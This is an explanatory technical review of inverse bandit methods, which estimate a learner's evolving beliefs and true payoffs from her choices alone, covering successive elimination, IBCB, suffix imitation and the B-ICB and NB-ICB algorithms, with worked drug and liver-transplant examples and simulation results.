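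Some learners' choices reveal only which option did better. Suppose a doctor decides in advance to choose between two drugs at random for her first 200 patients and then to prescribe whichever did better. She will experiment for 200 patients whether the difference between the drugs is large or tiny, so an observer can't infer its size from her choices. The observer can infer the size only if the learner adjusts how much she experiments based on the results.

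Successive elimination is an algorithm that does this. The learner tries all the remaining options in turn and drops one when its average result is worse than the best average by at least 2w, where

w = √(2 log T / n)

Here T is the total number of choices she will make and n is the number of times she has tried each remaining option. The observer can't see the averages, but he can count n. When she drops an option, the difference between the averages has just reached 2w, so 2w is a good estimate of the payoff gap. With T = 10,000, the estimated gap is 0.61 for a drug she drops after 200 tries and 0.30 for one she drops after 800.

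The same idea works for the upper confidence bound algorithm, which chooses the option with the highest sum of average result and w, where w is now calculated from each option's own n. The w term favours options the learner has rarely tried. She never drops an option for good, but whenever she switches from a worse option back to the best one, their sums must be nearly equal, so the gap between their averages is about the difference between their values of w. If at the last such switch she has tried the worse option 200 times and the best one 5,000 times, the estimated gap is 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24.

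Both estimates depend on knowing the algorithm. Without it, an observer could still rank the options by counting how often the learner chose each. The number of times an efficient learner tries a bad option is roughly log T divided by the squared gap, up to a constant. But that constant varies between options, and Guo and colleagues show that an estimate from the counts alone keeps a substantial error however long the record is. An observer who knows the algorithm but not how wide it makes w can still recover the gaps up to a common factor. For example, he could tell that one drug falls twice as far short of the best as another.

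They also proved a limit that applies to every learner and every method of estimation. Take a bandit whose rewards are 0 or 1 and whose options all have average payoffs between 0.25 and 0.75. Let N be the number of times the learner tries a particular worse option, and E[N] its expected value. There is always a second bandit such that, on at least one of the two, the observer's expected error about that option's payoff is at least

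(1/16) × min(1/√E[N], 1)

The learner has only N results from the option, and the error of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The observer's error can't shrink faster, because he hasn't seen the results and the other options provide no information about this one. For 100 tries, the lower bound on his error is about 0.006, well below the 0.04 by which an average of 100 results is typically off when the true payoff is 0.5. The bound is useful mainly for showing that the observer needs about four times as many tries to halve his error.

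For both algorithms, the expected error of the estimates is at most a constant times √(log(E[N]√K) / E[N]), where K is the number of options. Apart from the logarithm, this bound shrinks as fast as the limit allows, so the observer's error falls almost as quickly as if he had seen the rewards. But the guarantee requires a long record. With two options and a gap of 0.2, the theorem requires about 15,400 choices, which is probably more than most doctors ever make between two particular drugs.

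A learner who quickly stops trying bad options therefore leaves little evidence of how bad they are. With two options, her regret is the gap multiplied by N. If the gap is 0.3, a learner who tries the worse drug 800 times has a regret of 240, and one who tries it 50 times has a regret of 15. The second learner's patients do better, but the lower limit on the observer's error is four times as high. Large gaps are also harder to estimate than small ones, because the learner notices them sooner. In simulations with four options that paid 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 on average, the estimates were least accurate for the worst option.

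Guo and colleagues tested the method on a search for the best way to charge batteries, in which each option was a charging protocol and the reward was the battery's lifetime. The lifetimes were based on real experiments and physical simulations. With 20 protocols, the estimates improved as the record grew longer. The method suits this kind of problem because engineers know which algorithm chose their experiments. It is harder to apply to doctors, because an observer doesn't know what algorithm they follow and people often choose partly at random. Guo and colleagues leave randomized learners, such as posterior sampling, as an open problem.

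### Learners who update in batches

In *IBCB* (inverse batched contextual bandit), Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024) study learners who see a context before each choice and revise their estimates only at intervals. A film recommender, for example, may collect 1,000 responses before it updates. IBCB estimates the true reward parameter ρ_env.

The method turns each recorded choice into an inequality. The learner scores an option by her estimate of its reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and the option she chose must have scored at least as high as the others. The bonus depends only on the contexts and her past choices, which the observer can see. Her estimate also depends on the rewards, which he can't see, so he replaces them with the rewards that ρ_env would produce on average. The method then picks the smallest ρ_env that satisfies all the inequalities. This is a quadratic programme, a standard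 problem with fast solvers.

In the two-drug example, ρ_env is a single number ρ, the new drug's net benefit. Suppose the doctor updates her estimate after every patient. After n patients on the new drug, her expected estimate is nρ/(n + 1), and her bonus is 1/√(n + 1) if uncertainty has a weight of 1. She gives the new drug to three patients and then goes back to the standard one. Since she prescribed the new drug a third time, 2ρ/3 + 1/√3 was at least 0, so ρ is at least −0.87. Since she then switched back, 3ρ/4 + 1/2 was at most 0, so ρ is at most −0.67. The method's estimate would be −0.67, the value in this range closest to zero.

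Replacing the rewards with their averages leaves out luck. If the true benefit was 0.5 and three patients happened to do badly, the estimate would still be −0.67. Over a batch of 1,000 responses, most of the luck averages out, so the shortcut is safer for a recommender than for a doctor with a few dozen patients. In posterior sampling the bonus is random, so the observer replaces it with its average, which is 0.

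To test the estimates, Xu and colleagues ran the learner again on the recovered rewards and measured how often it repeated its original choices. In simulations with 20 batches of 1,000 choices, ten options per choice and slightly noisy rewards, IBCB scored 87.0%, compared with 80.8% for a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning that treats the learner as an expert. The learner itself scored 87.9% with access to the rewards. When the observer had only the first half of the record, IBCB fell to 82.7% and the Bayesian method to 72.9%, so modeling learning helped most when the learner was still inexperienced. IBCB was also more accurate than B-ICB, though B-ICB had to run on a sample of the data because it assumes an update after every choice.

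IBCB's advantage was smaller on real film ratings. When the learner used upper confidence bounds, IBCB reproduced the final policy 87.0% of the time and the expert model 83.0%, but recommendations based on the two estimates earned almost the same average reward, 0.192 and 0.189. When the learner used posterior sampling, IBCB reproduced the final policy less often than the expert model, 84.4% against 87.0%. Its clearest advantage was speed, as it took about 13 to 15 seconds and the expert model took 44 to 47.

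### Discarding the early choices

An observer can also avoid modelling the learning. Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, discard the first part of the record and fit a rule to the rest, a method they call suffix imitation. The rule scores each option by a weighted sum of its features and picks the highest. The observer chooses the weights that make the rule disagree least often with the learner's later choices. The observer doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm, but must assume that after the early phase the learner chooses the best option more than half the time in every context.

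Let η be the highest chance, in any context, that she makes a mistake after the early phase. Where the observer's rule picks the best option, it disagrees with her at most a share η of the time. Where it picks a wrong option, it disagrees with her at least 1 − η of the time. A wrong rule therefore shows up as extra disagreement of at least 1 − 2η, and with enough data the observer can detect it. If he keeps L choices with d features and K options, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average reward he loses per choice by following his rule is at most

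C / (1 − 2η) × √((d log K × log L + log(1/δ)) / L)

for some constant C. If η is 0.4, the first factor multiplies the bound by 5, but if η is 0.1, it multiplies it by only 1.25. Discarding more of the record lowers η, because the learner's later choices are better, but it also leaves fewer choices to learn from. Kong and colleagues show that for long records the exact cut-off matters little. If the observer discards the first T^0.9 of T choices, the bound shrinks at about the rate 1/√T, the same as the average regret of a standard learner who sees every reward. With T = 10,000 he discards about 4,000 choices, and with a million he discards about a quarter.

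The assumption about η is stronger than it looks. Kong and colleagues argue that standard algorithms satisfy it because their total regret grows slowly, so their mistakes become rare. But this argument concerns the average over all contexts, and a doctor who is nearly always right may still be wrong most of the time about a rare kind of patient. They also assume a minimum gap between the best option and the next best in every context, which excludes patients for whom two drugs are almost equally good. If a greedy doctor has settled on the worse drug, the observer will copy her mistake.

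The observer also can't check the assumption on real data, because he doesn't know which choices were best. Kong and colleagues suggest checking whether the learner becomes more predictable. She did in their simulations, where a rule fitted to the last part of the record was about 10 percentage points more accurate on new choices from that part than a rule fitted to the first part was on new choices from the first. But becoming more predictable doesn't show that her choices are good, since a doctor with a fixed bad habit is also predictable.

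All of the experiments were simulations, the main ones with 200 options, 50 features and up to 10,000 choices. Imitating the whole record gave less accurate weights than the learner's own. With the best cut-off, the observer's weights were about as accurate as the learner's, but finding that cut-off required knowing the true weights. The T^0.9 rule did poorly on short records and approached the best result on long ones.

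Kong and colleagues' conclusion that the learner's utility function is "entirely recoverable" from her choices goes further than their theorem. They acknowledge earlier in the paper that many parameters can produce the same ranking of options. For example, doubling every weight changes none of the rule's choices, so the observer can learn which drug is better for each patient but not by how much. Guo and colleagues can estimate the size of the difference because they use the period when the learner is still trying bad options, and suffix imitation discards most of that period.

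The T^0.9 rule also discards most of the learning. Kong and colleagues say they aim for one usable policy and do not try to reconstruct how the learner changed. In a record of 25 patients on the new drug with results averaging 0.5, the rule would remove the first 18. The mean of the doctor's belief rises from 0 to 0.47 over those 18 patients and only from 0.47 to 0.48 over the last seven, so the rule would discard nearly all the evidence of when she changed her mind.

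## Inverse contextual bandits: the model and its two algorithms

Hüyük and colleagues first posted their work on inverse contextual bandits in July 2021 and published it at a machine-learning conference in 2022. They use every case in the record, including the early ones that suffix imitation discards, to estimate the doctor's belief before each choice and the true payoffs she was learning about. The first of their two algorithms, the Bayesian B-ICB, assumes that she learns by Bayes' rule and infers what results she probably saw. The second, the nonparametric NB-ICB, assumes only that her beliefs change gradually.

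### The formal problem

For each case t, the record contains a list of features for every option a, written x_t[a], and the option the decision-maker chose, a_t. The features describe options, so the options can differ from case to case. When a donor liver arrives, for example, the options are the patients then on the waiting list. The features describe each patient and how well the organ would suit them, and the model uses one set of weights to score all the patients.

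The observer assumes that every case goes as follows:

1. The decision-maker starts with a belief β_t, a probability distribution over the reward weights.
2. She draws one set of weights, ρ_t, at random from that belief.
3. She chooses the option that looks best under ρ_t, apart from occasional slips.
4. She gets a reward r_t, which depends on the true reward parameter ρ_env.
5. She combines β_t with the features, the choice and the reward to form her next belief.

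The second and third steps are posterior sampling. The record contains the features and the choices but none of the weights, beliefs or rewards. The inverse contextual bandit problem is to infer ρ_env and the belief trajectory β_1 to β_T from this record.

The decision-maker's choice doesn't affect which case comes next, so the best option under a given set of weights is the one with the highest expected reward. This makes the model much easier to compute than the economists' forward-looking models.

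Even an observer who knows the doctor's updating rule can't work out her opinion of a drug from the record, because the rule needs the reward as an input and he doesn't see the reward. If her belief were about a hidden state, such as a patient's diagnosis, he could repeat her calculation from the test results in the file. Hüyük and colleagues compare the doctor to an input-output hidden Markov model, a standard model in which a hidden state changes in response to inputs and produces outputs. Her belief is the hidden state, the drawn weights are the output, and the features, choice and reward are the input. The usual methods for fitting such a model require both the inputs and the outputs, but the observer sees only the features and the choice, not the reward or the drawn weights.

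The problem is still solvable because the model relates the missing quantities to one another. All the rewards come from the same ρ_env, and each choice is evidence about the weights drawn just before it. Those weights are evidence about the belief, which depends on the earlier rewards. The order of the cases therefore affects the observer's estimate. It wouldn't if the doctor already knew the payoffs, because each choice would then be separate evidence about the same weights.

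### The learner that B-ICB assumes

B-ICB assumes that rewards are linear in the features, with normal noise:

r_t = ρ_env · x_t[a_t] + noise of variance σ²

The dot means multiplying each weight by its feature and adding up the results. The decision-maker's belief is a normal distribution over the weights, with a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The matrix contains the variance of each weight and the covariance of each pair. After she chooses an option with features x and gets a reward r, her belief becomes:

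new Σ = (Σ⁻¹ + x xᵀ / σ²)⁻¹

new μ = new Σ × (Σ⁻¹ μ + r x / σ²)

Here x xᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of features. With a single feature, these are the same rules the doctor used to add precisions and take averages for her two drugs.

With two features, the doctor can also learn about one kind of patient by treating another. In this example, the new drug's first feature is always 1, and its second is 1 for patients over 70 and 0 for everyone else. Both features are 0 for the standard drug. The first weight is the new drug's benefit for younger patients, and the second is its extra benefit for older ones. The doctor's initial belief about the weights has mean (0, 0), variance 1 for each weight and no covariance, and σ is 1.

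Her first patient is over 70, takes the new drug and has a result of 0.9. The features are (1, 1), so Σ⁻¹ changes from the identity matrix to one with 2s on the diagonal and 1s off it. Inverting that gives a variance of 2/3 for each weight and a covariance of −1/3. Her mean becomes (0.3, 0.3). She can't tell whether the drug works for everyone or mainly for older patients, so she raises both estimates equally. The negative covariance means that if one weight is higher than she thinks, the other is probably lower.

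Her second patient is younger, with features (1, 0), and has a result of −0.6 on the new drug. The variances fall to 0.4 and 0.6, the covariance becomes −0.2, and the mean moves to (−0.06, 0.48). The bad result lowers her estimate of the drug's benefit for younger patients. It also raises her estimate of the extra benefit for older ones, because the first patient's good result now seems to have depended more on age. Her overall estimate for older patients, the sum of the two weights, falls from 0.60 to 0.42.

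The rule for choosing is a soft one. Given the drawn weights ρ_t, the probability of choosing option a is

exp(α × ρ_t · x_t[a]) / (sum of the same expression over all options)

The parameter α sets how reliably she picks the option that looks best under those weights. If she draws (0.2, 0.1) for a third patient, who is over 70, the new drug looks better by 0.3. She prescribes it 57% of the time if α is 1 and 99.8% of the time if α is 20. If α is 0, she chooses at random, and as α grows without limit, the rule becomes exact posterior sampling. Her choices therefore vary both because she is uncertain about the weights and because she sometimes picks the option that looks worse under the weights she drew. An observer who sets α too high has to attribute these mistakes to uncertainty or to changes in her beliefs.

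The noise σ determines how much she can learn from one result. If a weight has variance 1 and σ is 1, a single result halves the variance. If σ is 0.1, it reduces the variance to about 0.01, so she has learned nearly everything about that weight from one patient. The observer fixes σ in advance, but this doesn't fix the speed of learning, because B-ICB estimates her initial covariance. If σ is 0.1 and the initial variance is 0.01, the first result again halves the variance.

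The observer can't freely estimate α and σ along with the other parameters, because doubling σ, every weight and the standard deviations of the belief while halving α would leave the probability of every choice unchanged. Fixing α amounts to choosing the unit of reward. In their experiments, Hüyük and colleagues set α to 20 and σ to 0.10, so an advantage equal to one standard deviation of the noise multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 7.4. The model also assumes that the decision-maker knows how reliable her evidence is, since it uses the same σ for the real noise and for her updating, so it doesn't fit a doctor who trusts single cases too much.

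### Drawing the results the doctor might have seen

The formula for the new Σ contains no reward, so the covariance depends only on the prior and the choices, as Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) point out for the same kind of normal belief in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*. Once the observer has guessed the first belief, he can therefore calculate every later covariance from the choices. The formula for the new μ does contain the reward, so he has to reconstruct the means. Given the first belief and the choices, a full set of rewards determines every later belief, so B-ICB looks for plausible rewards.

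B-ICB alternates between two stages. In the first, it holds its estimates of ρ_env and β_1 fixed and draws many sets of rewards and weights that could explain the record. In the second, it adjusts ρ_env and β_1 to make those draws more probable. The scheme resembles expectation-maximization, a common way of fitting models with missing data. Economists handle unseen results by simulating many histories and then checking how well each one predicts the choices, but most of those histories fit badly. B-ICB uses the choices to guide its draws, so more of them are plausible.

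The first stage draws from the joint distribution of rewards and weights given the record. The observer can't sample from this distribution directly, so he uses Gibbs sampling, alternating between drawing all the rewards given the current weights and drawing all the weights given the new rewards. If each draw comes from the correct conditional distribution, the sequence converges to the joint distribution.

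The rewards are the easy half. Hüyük and colleagues prove, in their Lemma 1, that given the weights ρ_1 to ρ_T and the current estimates, the T rewards together follow a normal distribution. To write it down, let Z_t be a matrix with one row per feature and one column per case. Its first t − 1 columns contain the features of the options chosen before case t, divided by σ², and the other columns are zeros. Let g be the list of rewards that ρ_env predicts for the chosen options, each divided by σ². The covariance C and mean m of the rewards are then:

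C = (I/σ² + Z_2ᵀ Σ_2 Z_2 + … + Z_Tᵀ Σ_T Z_T)⁻¹

m = C × [g + Z_2ᵀ(ρ_2 − Σ_2 Σ_1⁻¹ μ_1) + … + Z_Tᵀ(ρ_T − Σ_T Σ_1⁻¹ μ_1)]

For each reward, the formula combines what ρ_env predicts (the term g) with evidence from her later choices (the remaining terms). If the weights behind those choices favour the new drug more than her first belief did, she probably saw good results with it in between. C doesn't depend on the drawn weights or rewards, so a program needs to compute it only once for each estimate of β_1.

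Suppose the record contains only the doctor's first two patients, both of whom got the new drug. The observer's current guess at ρ_env is (0.1, 0.1), his guess at her first belief is correct, and his current draw for the weights behind her second choice is (0.8, 0.5). For the first patient, ρ_env predicts a reward of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, with precision 1. Under the drawn weights, the drug is worth 1.3 for an older patient, which on its own would put the first reward at about 1.95, with precision 2/3. The observer averages the two estimates by precision and draws the first reward from the resulting distribution, which has mean 0.9 and variance 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. No later choice depends on the second reward, so he draws it from the prediction of ρ_env alone, which has mean 0.1 and variance 1.

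If he draws 0.9 and −0.6, the results she actually saw, the updating equations recover her true beliefs, with mean (0.3, 0.3) before the second patient and (−0.06, 0.48) after. Another draw would give different beliefs, and the spread over many draws shows how uncertain the reconstruction is.

### Drawing the weights behind each choice

Given the rewards, the weights behind different choices are independent, so the observer can draw them one case at a time. The distribution for case t is proportional to

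P(ρ_t | β_t) × P(a_t | x_t, ρ_t)

The first factor is the probability of the weights under her belief, and the second is the probability of her choice given those weights. The product isn't a normal distribution, and there is no simple formula for sampling from it, so B-ICB uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. The algorithm proposes a new value, then randomly either moves to it or keeps the current one, with odds that favour the more probable value. B-ICB draws its proposals from her belief, so the first factor cancels and the odds of moving depend only on how probable each value makes her choice.

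As printed, the algorithm makes the decision in an unusual way. For each case it draws two fresh sets of weights, ρ′ and ρ″, from the belief. It keeps ρ′ with probability

min(1, P(a_t | x_t, ρ′) / P(a_t | x_t, ρ″))

and otherwise keeps ρ″. Take the second patient again and let α be 1. If ρ′ is (0.4, 0.1), the doctor would have chosen the new drug 60% of the time, and if ρ″ is (−0.2, 0.3), 45% of the time. The observer keeps ρ′. With the labels the other way round, he would keep the worse explanation with probability 0.45/0.60, or 75%.

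In the standard version of the algorithm, ρ″ would be the value left over from the previous round, so the algorithm could keep a value that explains the choices well for many rounds. The printed version draws two new values each round and can never do better than the better of the two. It therefore only approximates the distribution it is meant to sample from. Suppose 5% of the weights drawn from her estimated belief would make her 90% likely to choose as she did, and the other 95% would make her 10% likely to. By Bayes' rule, the first group should make up 32% of the draws, but the printed step gives it about 9%. The error is largest when a choice is surprising given her estimated belief, which is also when the estimate should change most. An implementer can correct this by keeping the weights from the previous round and proposing only one new set.

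### Improving the estimates

After enough rounds, the observer has N sampled sets of rewards and weights. He averages their log-probabilities as a function of ρ_env and β_1, adds the log of his prior over these parameters, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that increases the total fastest.

The direction for ρ_env is easy to work out. Leaving out the prior, it is the average over the draws of

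sum over cases of (r_t − ρ_env · x_t[a_t]) × x_t[a_t] / σ²

This is the gradient for an ordinary regression of the drawn rewards on the features of the chosen options. For the initial mean μ_1, the direction is Σ_1⁻¹ times the average over the draws of

sum over cases of (ρ_t − μ_t)

The step raises her initial mean if the weights behind her choices are typically higher than the beliefs the observer has calculated for her. A program can compute the gradient for the initial covariance Σ_1 automatically, but it has to keep Σ_1 a valid covariance matrix, for instance by adjusting a triangular factor of Σ_1.

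For the two-patient record, the first drawn reward is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 above the prediction, and the second is 0.1 − (−0.6) = 0.7 below it. The direction for ρ_env is 0.7 × (1, 1) − 0.7 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.7), and a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.17). If the weights kept for the two choices are (0.5, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.1), their differences from the belief means add up to (0.6, 0), and the estimate of her initial mean moves from (0, 0) to (0.06, 0). A single draw is mostly luck, but over many draws the second reward would average 0.1, as ρ_env predicts, and have no effect on the step. The first would still average well above 0.2 as long as her later choice suggested a good result.

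This is how choices alone can provide information about ρ_env. The observer draws rewards using his current estimate of ρ_env, so if the later choices contained no information, the draws would on average leave that estimate unchanged. B-ICB can also infer a ρ_env that the decision-maker hasn't reached herself. In the one-feature example, the doctor's mean after three patients on the new drug was 0.375. If an observer infers that mean and knows that she started from 0 with variance 1, he can work out that her results averaged 0.5.

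In their experiments, Hüyük and colleagues took 100 gradient steps, each based on 1,000 draws taken after discarding an initial 1,000 to let the sampler settle. They adjusted the step size with RMSprop, a standard method, at a learning rate of 0.001. With 500 cases per simulated record, this comes to at least 50 million draws of weights. Xu and colleagues estimate that the computation B-ICB requires grows with the square of the number of choices. In their test on film ratings, B-ICB took about 145 seconds even on a sample of the data, roughly three times as long as the method that treats the learner as an expert.

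B-ICB returns a single estimate of ρ_env and N sampled belief trajectories, which an observer can average or use to draw an uncertainty band. The band is too narrow because every trajectory uses the same estimates of β_1 and ρ_env, as though both were certain. It has zero width at the first case, where every trajectory starts from the estimate of β_1. The method may also converge to a local optimum, so it helps to run it from several starting points.

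### Beliefs that only have to change gradually

In B-ICB, beliefs change only in response to the rewards of recorded choices. A doctor may also change her mind because she has read a trial, talked to a colleague or received a new guideline, and B-ICB fits such changes poorly once she has some experience. After 100 patients on the new drug, the one-feature doctor moves her mean by only 1/102 of the gap between a new result and what she expected. Under B-ICB, a sudden rise of 0.5 in her mean would therefore require a result 51 points better than expected, when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

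NB-ICB removes the reward and the update, steps 4 and 5 of the original scheme, from the model. It instead treats the belief trajectory as a random walk, in which each belief equals the previous one plus a random step, and infers which walks are consistent with the choices. The decision-maker still draws weights and chooses softly, but β_t is now only the mean of her belief, and the covariance around it is a constant matrix, Σ_P.

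The observer sets two matrices. Σ_B is the covariance of the steps from one belief to the next, so it controls how fast beliefs can change. Σ_P controls how much the weights behind individual choices vary around the belief. If a doctor gives different drugs to similar patients a week apart, the observer can attribute the difference to random variation in her weights when Σ_P is large, or to a change in her beliefs when Σ_B is large.

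The algorithm again alternates between two draws, and the observer draws the weights by the same two-draw comparison, so the correction is the same too. The other half now consists of drawing all the beliefs at once. Hüyük and colleagues show in Lemma 2 that, given the weights, the beliefs follow a normal distribution with

covariance = ((Σ_T ⊗ Σ_B)⁻¹ + (I ⊗ Σ_P)⁻¹)⁻¹

mean = covariance × (I ⊗ Σ_P)⁻¹ × (all the weights in one long list)

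Σ_T is a matrix with an entry for each pair of cases. For a random walk, the entry for cases i and j is the smaller of i and j. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of the first matrix multiplies a full copy of the second, so the result covers every combination of case and feature. The first term in the covariance comes from the random walk, and the second comes from the drawn weights. The mean is a smoothed version of the weights.

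Take the two-patient record once more, with weights of (0.5, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.1) behind the choices. If Σ_P and Σ_B are both the identity matrix, the features separate, and for each feature the formula gives

first belief = (2 × first weight + second weight) / 5

second belief = (first weight + 3 × second weight) / 5

The average beliefs are therefore (0.28, 0.10) and (0.34, 0.10). The observer draws beliefs from a distribution centred on these averages, draws new weights given those beliefs, and repeats. If he makes Σ_P ten times as large as Σ_B, he trusts the individual weights less, so the beliefs stay much closer to the random walk's starting point of zero, and the averages for the first feature fall to 0.07 and 0.10.

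Hüyük and colleagues used that ratio of ten to one, with variances of 0.0005 in Σ_P and 0.00005 in Σ_B. A weight varies around her belief with a standard deviation of 0.022, and the belief moves by about 0.007 per case, or about 0.16 over 500 cases and 0.35 over 2,500. In the middle of a long record, the average belief given the weights is a weighted mean of the weights at neighbouring cases, in which each case further away counts 73% as much as the one before it. The case itself and the nine on each side contribute about 95% of the total. With equal variances, each further case would count only 38% as much. The final estimates are smoothed over more cases than this, because the drawn weights depend on the estimated beliefs around them.

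The random-walk prior makes many small changes more probable than one large one. A single jump of ten standard deviations has a density e^50 times lower than no change, while ten steps of one standard deviation each have a combined density only e^5 times lower. A sudden change of practice is therefore likely to look somewhat more gradual in the estimates than it was. Enough choices before and after the change can still outweigh the prior, and NB-ICB did detect abrupt changes in simulations.

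With the published settings, the prior also assumes that the decision-maker starts with almost no opinion about any feature. The first entry of Σ_T is 1, so the first belief has variance Σ_B around zero, and each weight is probably within 0.014 of zero at the first case. This poorly describes a transplant centre whose record begins after years of practice. Hüyük and colleagues note that the algorithm works with any Σ_T. Adding the same constant to every entry would allow a wider range of starting beliefs without changing how the beliefs move afterwards.

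The reported results use 1,000 sampled trajectories, obtained by running 20,000 rounds, discarding the first 10,000 and keeping every tenth one after that. This algorithm involves no gradient steps or other optimisation.

NB-ICB doesn't estimate ρ_env because its model no longer includes it. In B-ICB, the true parameter generates the rewards, which move the beliefs towards it. NB-ICB lets the beliefs move in any direction, so even the last one needn't be close to the truth. This also makes it unclear whether a changed weight reflects new knowledge or new values.

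### What each version assumes and returns

| | B-ICB | NB-ICB |
|---|---|---|
| Why beliefs change | Bayes' rule applied to unseen rewards | No reason given; changes are probably small |
| Certainty | Grows with every informative result | Constant, set by Σ_P |
| Form of the rewards | Linear in the features, normal noise | Any formula for an option's expected reward |
| What the observer sets | α, σ and a prior for ρ_env and β_1 | α, Σ_P and Σ_B |
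| What the method returns | ρ_env and a belief trajectory | A belief trajectory |

NB-ICB requires the observer to choose a formula that combines weights and features into the value of an option, because the step that draws the weights uses the probability of each choice given those weights. The formula doesn't have to be linear. Hüyük and colleagues say that NB-ICB imposes no restrictions at all on the form of the rewards. That is true of the noise in the rewards, which plays no part in the algorithm, but not of this formula.

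NB-ICB holds certainty constant, which can distort the inferred trajectory. The one-feature doctor went from prescribing the new drug 77% of the time to 99% between her third and twenty-fourth patients on it, mostly because she grew more certain. An observer who used NB-ICB with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is correct for the third patient, could explain the 99% only by a mean of about 1.2. He would conclude that her opinion of the drug had tripled when it had risen by about a quarter. B-ICB avoids this mistake if she learns by Bayes' rule, because it calculates her growing certainty from the number of patients she has treated.

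Which version to use therefore depends on how the decision-maker learned and what the analysis is for. B-ICB better suits someone who learns mainly from their own cases, and NB-ICB someone whose practice may have followed guidelines or advice. In simulations, each version was generally more accurate on the kind of learner it was designed for. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that a health authority could turn the ρ_env from B-ICB into an explicit guideline, which might do better than anything in the record because it would describe what the doctors were learning towards. The guideline would be only as good as the assumption that experience was bringing the doctors' beliefs closer to the truth.

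## How the inferred beliefs were tested

Nobody records what a doctor believes before each prescription, so an observer can't compare the inferred beliefs with the real ones. Hüyük and colleagues therefore tested their algorithms on simulated decision-makers, whose beliefs they knew exactly.

### Seven simulated decision-makers

The simulated decision-makers allocated donor livers. Hüyük and colleagues took the features of real organs and patients from the US transplant registry and used 500 organ arrivals in each record. For each organ, the decision-maker chose between two patients using eight features, including age, blood-group mismatch and creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function). The investigators got a plausible true reward parameter, ρ_env, from a linear regression of survival time on these features among real transplant recipients. All the decision-makers followed the soft choice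 rule with α = 20, and the investigators ran each simulation five times.

- The stationary decision-maker knows ρ_env from the start.
- The sampling learner updates normal beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses by posterior sampling, as B-ICB assumes.
- The optimistic learner updates in the same way but adds a bonus for uncertainty to each patient's score.
- The greedy learner also updates in this way but scores patients only by the mean of its belief.
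- The stepping learner gives every feature equal weight for the first 250 organs and then switches to ρ_env, as a transplant centre might after a new guideline.
- The linear learner moves from equal weights to ρ_env at a steady pace over the whole record.
- The regressing learner moves from equal weights to ρ_env over the first half of the record and back again over the second.

The simplest method compared with B-ICB and NB-ICB assumed equal weights throughout and made no use of the record. Static inverse reinforcement learning fitted one set of weights to all 500 choices, which assumes that the decision-maker never learned. An interval version divided the record into 5, 10 or 500 equal parts and fitted each separately, and a change-point version also estimated where to divide it.

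Two other methods estimate only ρ_env. I-SPI, the soft-improvement method of Jacq and colleagues, amounts in a bandit to assuming that the learner's choices become less random over time. T-REX learns rewards from examples ranked from worse to better. Hüyük and colleagues had no such ranking, so they ranked every later choice above every earlier one.

### Errors in the belief trajectories

For each case, the belief error is the sum, over the eight features, of the absolute difference between the true and estimated mean weights. The table gives the average over all cases, with standard errors in brackets. For scale, the equal weights are −1/8 each, so their absolute values add to 1.

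| Decision-maker | Equal weights | Static method | Change-point method, 5 parts | B-ICB | NB-ICB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.477 (0.00) | 0.252 (0.24) | 0.272 (0.04) | 0.120 (0.03) | 0.201 (0.02) |
| Sampling | 0.395 (0.03) | 0.206 (0.09) | 0.334 (0.03) | 0.140 (0.01) | 0.178 (0.01) |
| Optimistic | 0.391 (0.03) | 0.241 (0.19) | 0.280 (0.02) | 0.121 (0.01) | 0.152 (0.04) |
| Greedy | 0.385 (0.02) | 0.248 (0.20) | 0.277 (0.02) | 0.120 (0.01) | 0.149 (0.03) |
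| Stepping | 0.238 (0.00) | 0.262 (0.02) | 0.294 (0.04) | 0.234 (0.01) | 0.150 (0.01) |
| Linear | 0.238 (0.00) | 0.165 (0.01) | 0.282 (0.02) | 0.153 (0.01) | 0.134 (0.01) |
| Regressing | 0.238 (0.00) | 0.154 (0.01) | 0.278 (0.01) | 0.147 (0.02) | 0.140 (0.01) |

B-ICB had the lowest error for the stationary decision-maker and the three learners who update by Bayes' rule. NB-ICB had the lowest error for the stepping, linear and regressing learners, whose weights follow a preset path.

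B-ICB's lead over the static method is less certain than the averages suggest. In all four cases where B-ICB came first, its lead was smaller than the static method's standard error. The static method's assumption is exactly right for the stationary decision-maker, so it should have done well there. Its average error was 0.252 with a standard error of 0.24, so most of the error probably came from one or two runs in which the fitting went wrong.

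The stepping learner gives the clearest evidence that an algorithm followed a change. This learner spends half the record at the equal weights and half at the true weights, which are 0.477 apart. A fixed estimate's distances from the two must add up to at least 0.477, so its average error is at least half that, or about 0.238. NB-ICB's error of 0.150 is well below this limit. B-ICB's error of 0.234 is barely below it, as expected, because B-ICB fits sudden changes poorly.

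The linear and regressing learners are a weaker test. An observer who always reported the midpoint between equal and true weights would have an average error of only about 0.119 (0.477/4). No method in the table did that well, so NB-ICB's errors of 0.134 and 0.140 don't show that it tracked how these learners' weights changed. It may only have estimated their average weights better than the static method did.

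Cutting the record into parts mostly made the estimates less accurate. For the stationary decision-maker, the average error rose from 0.252 with one part to 0.294 with five, 0.424 with ten and 1.168 with 500, where the method had to estimate eight weights from a single choice. Hüyük and colleagues attribute this to each part having less data and to there being no link between neighbouring parts. Both of their own algorithms link neighbouring cases.

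All these errors concern only the mean of the belief, so the tests don't show how well B-ICB recovers a learner's growing certainty.

### Errors in the true payoffs

By the same measure, B-ICB also had the lowest average error estimating ρ_env for all seven decision-makers. For the sampling learner, the errors were 0.149 for B-ICB, 0.206 for I-SPI and 0.224 for the static method, but the standard errors for I-SPI and the static method were about 0.1. The difference was clearest for the stepping learner, where the error was 0.161 for B-ICB and 0.237 for both other methods. B-ICB therefore estimated where this learner ended up much better than it estimated the path there. For the regressing learner, which moves away from the truth for half the record, the three methods had nearly equal errors of 0.246 to 0.251.

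I-SPI's results were close to the static method's throughout. I-SPI also assumes that choices become less random, but this assumption does not capture changes in a learner's weights.

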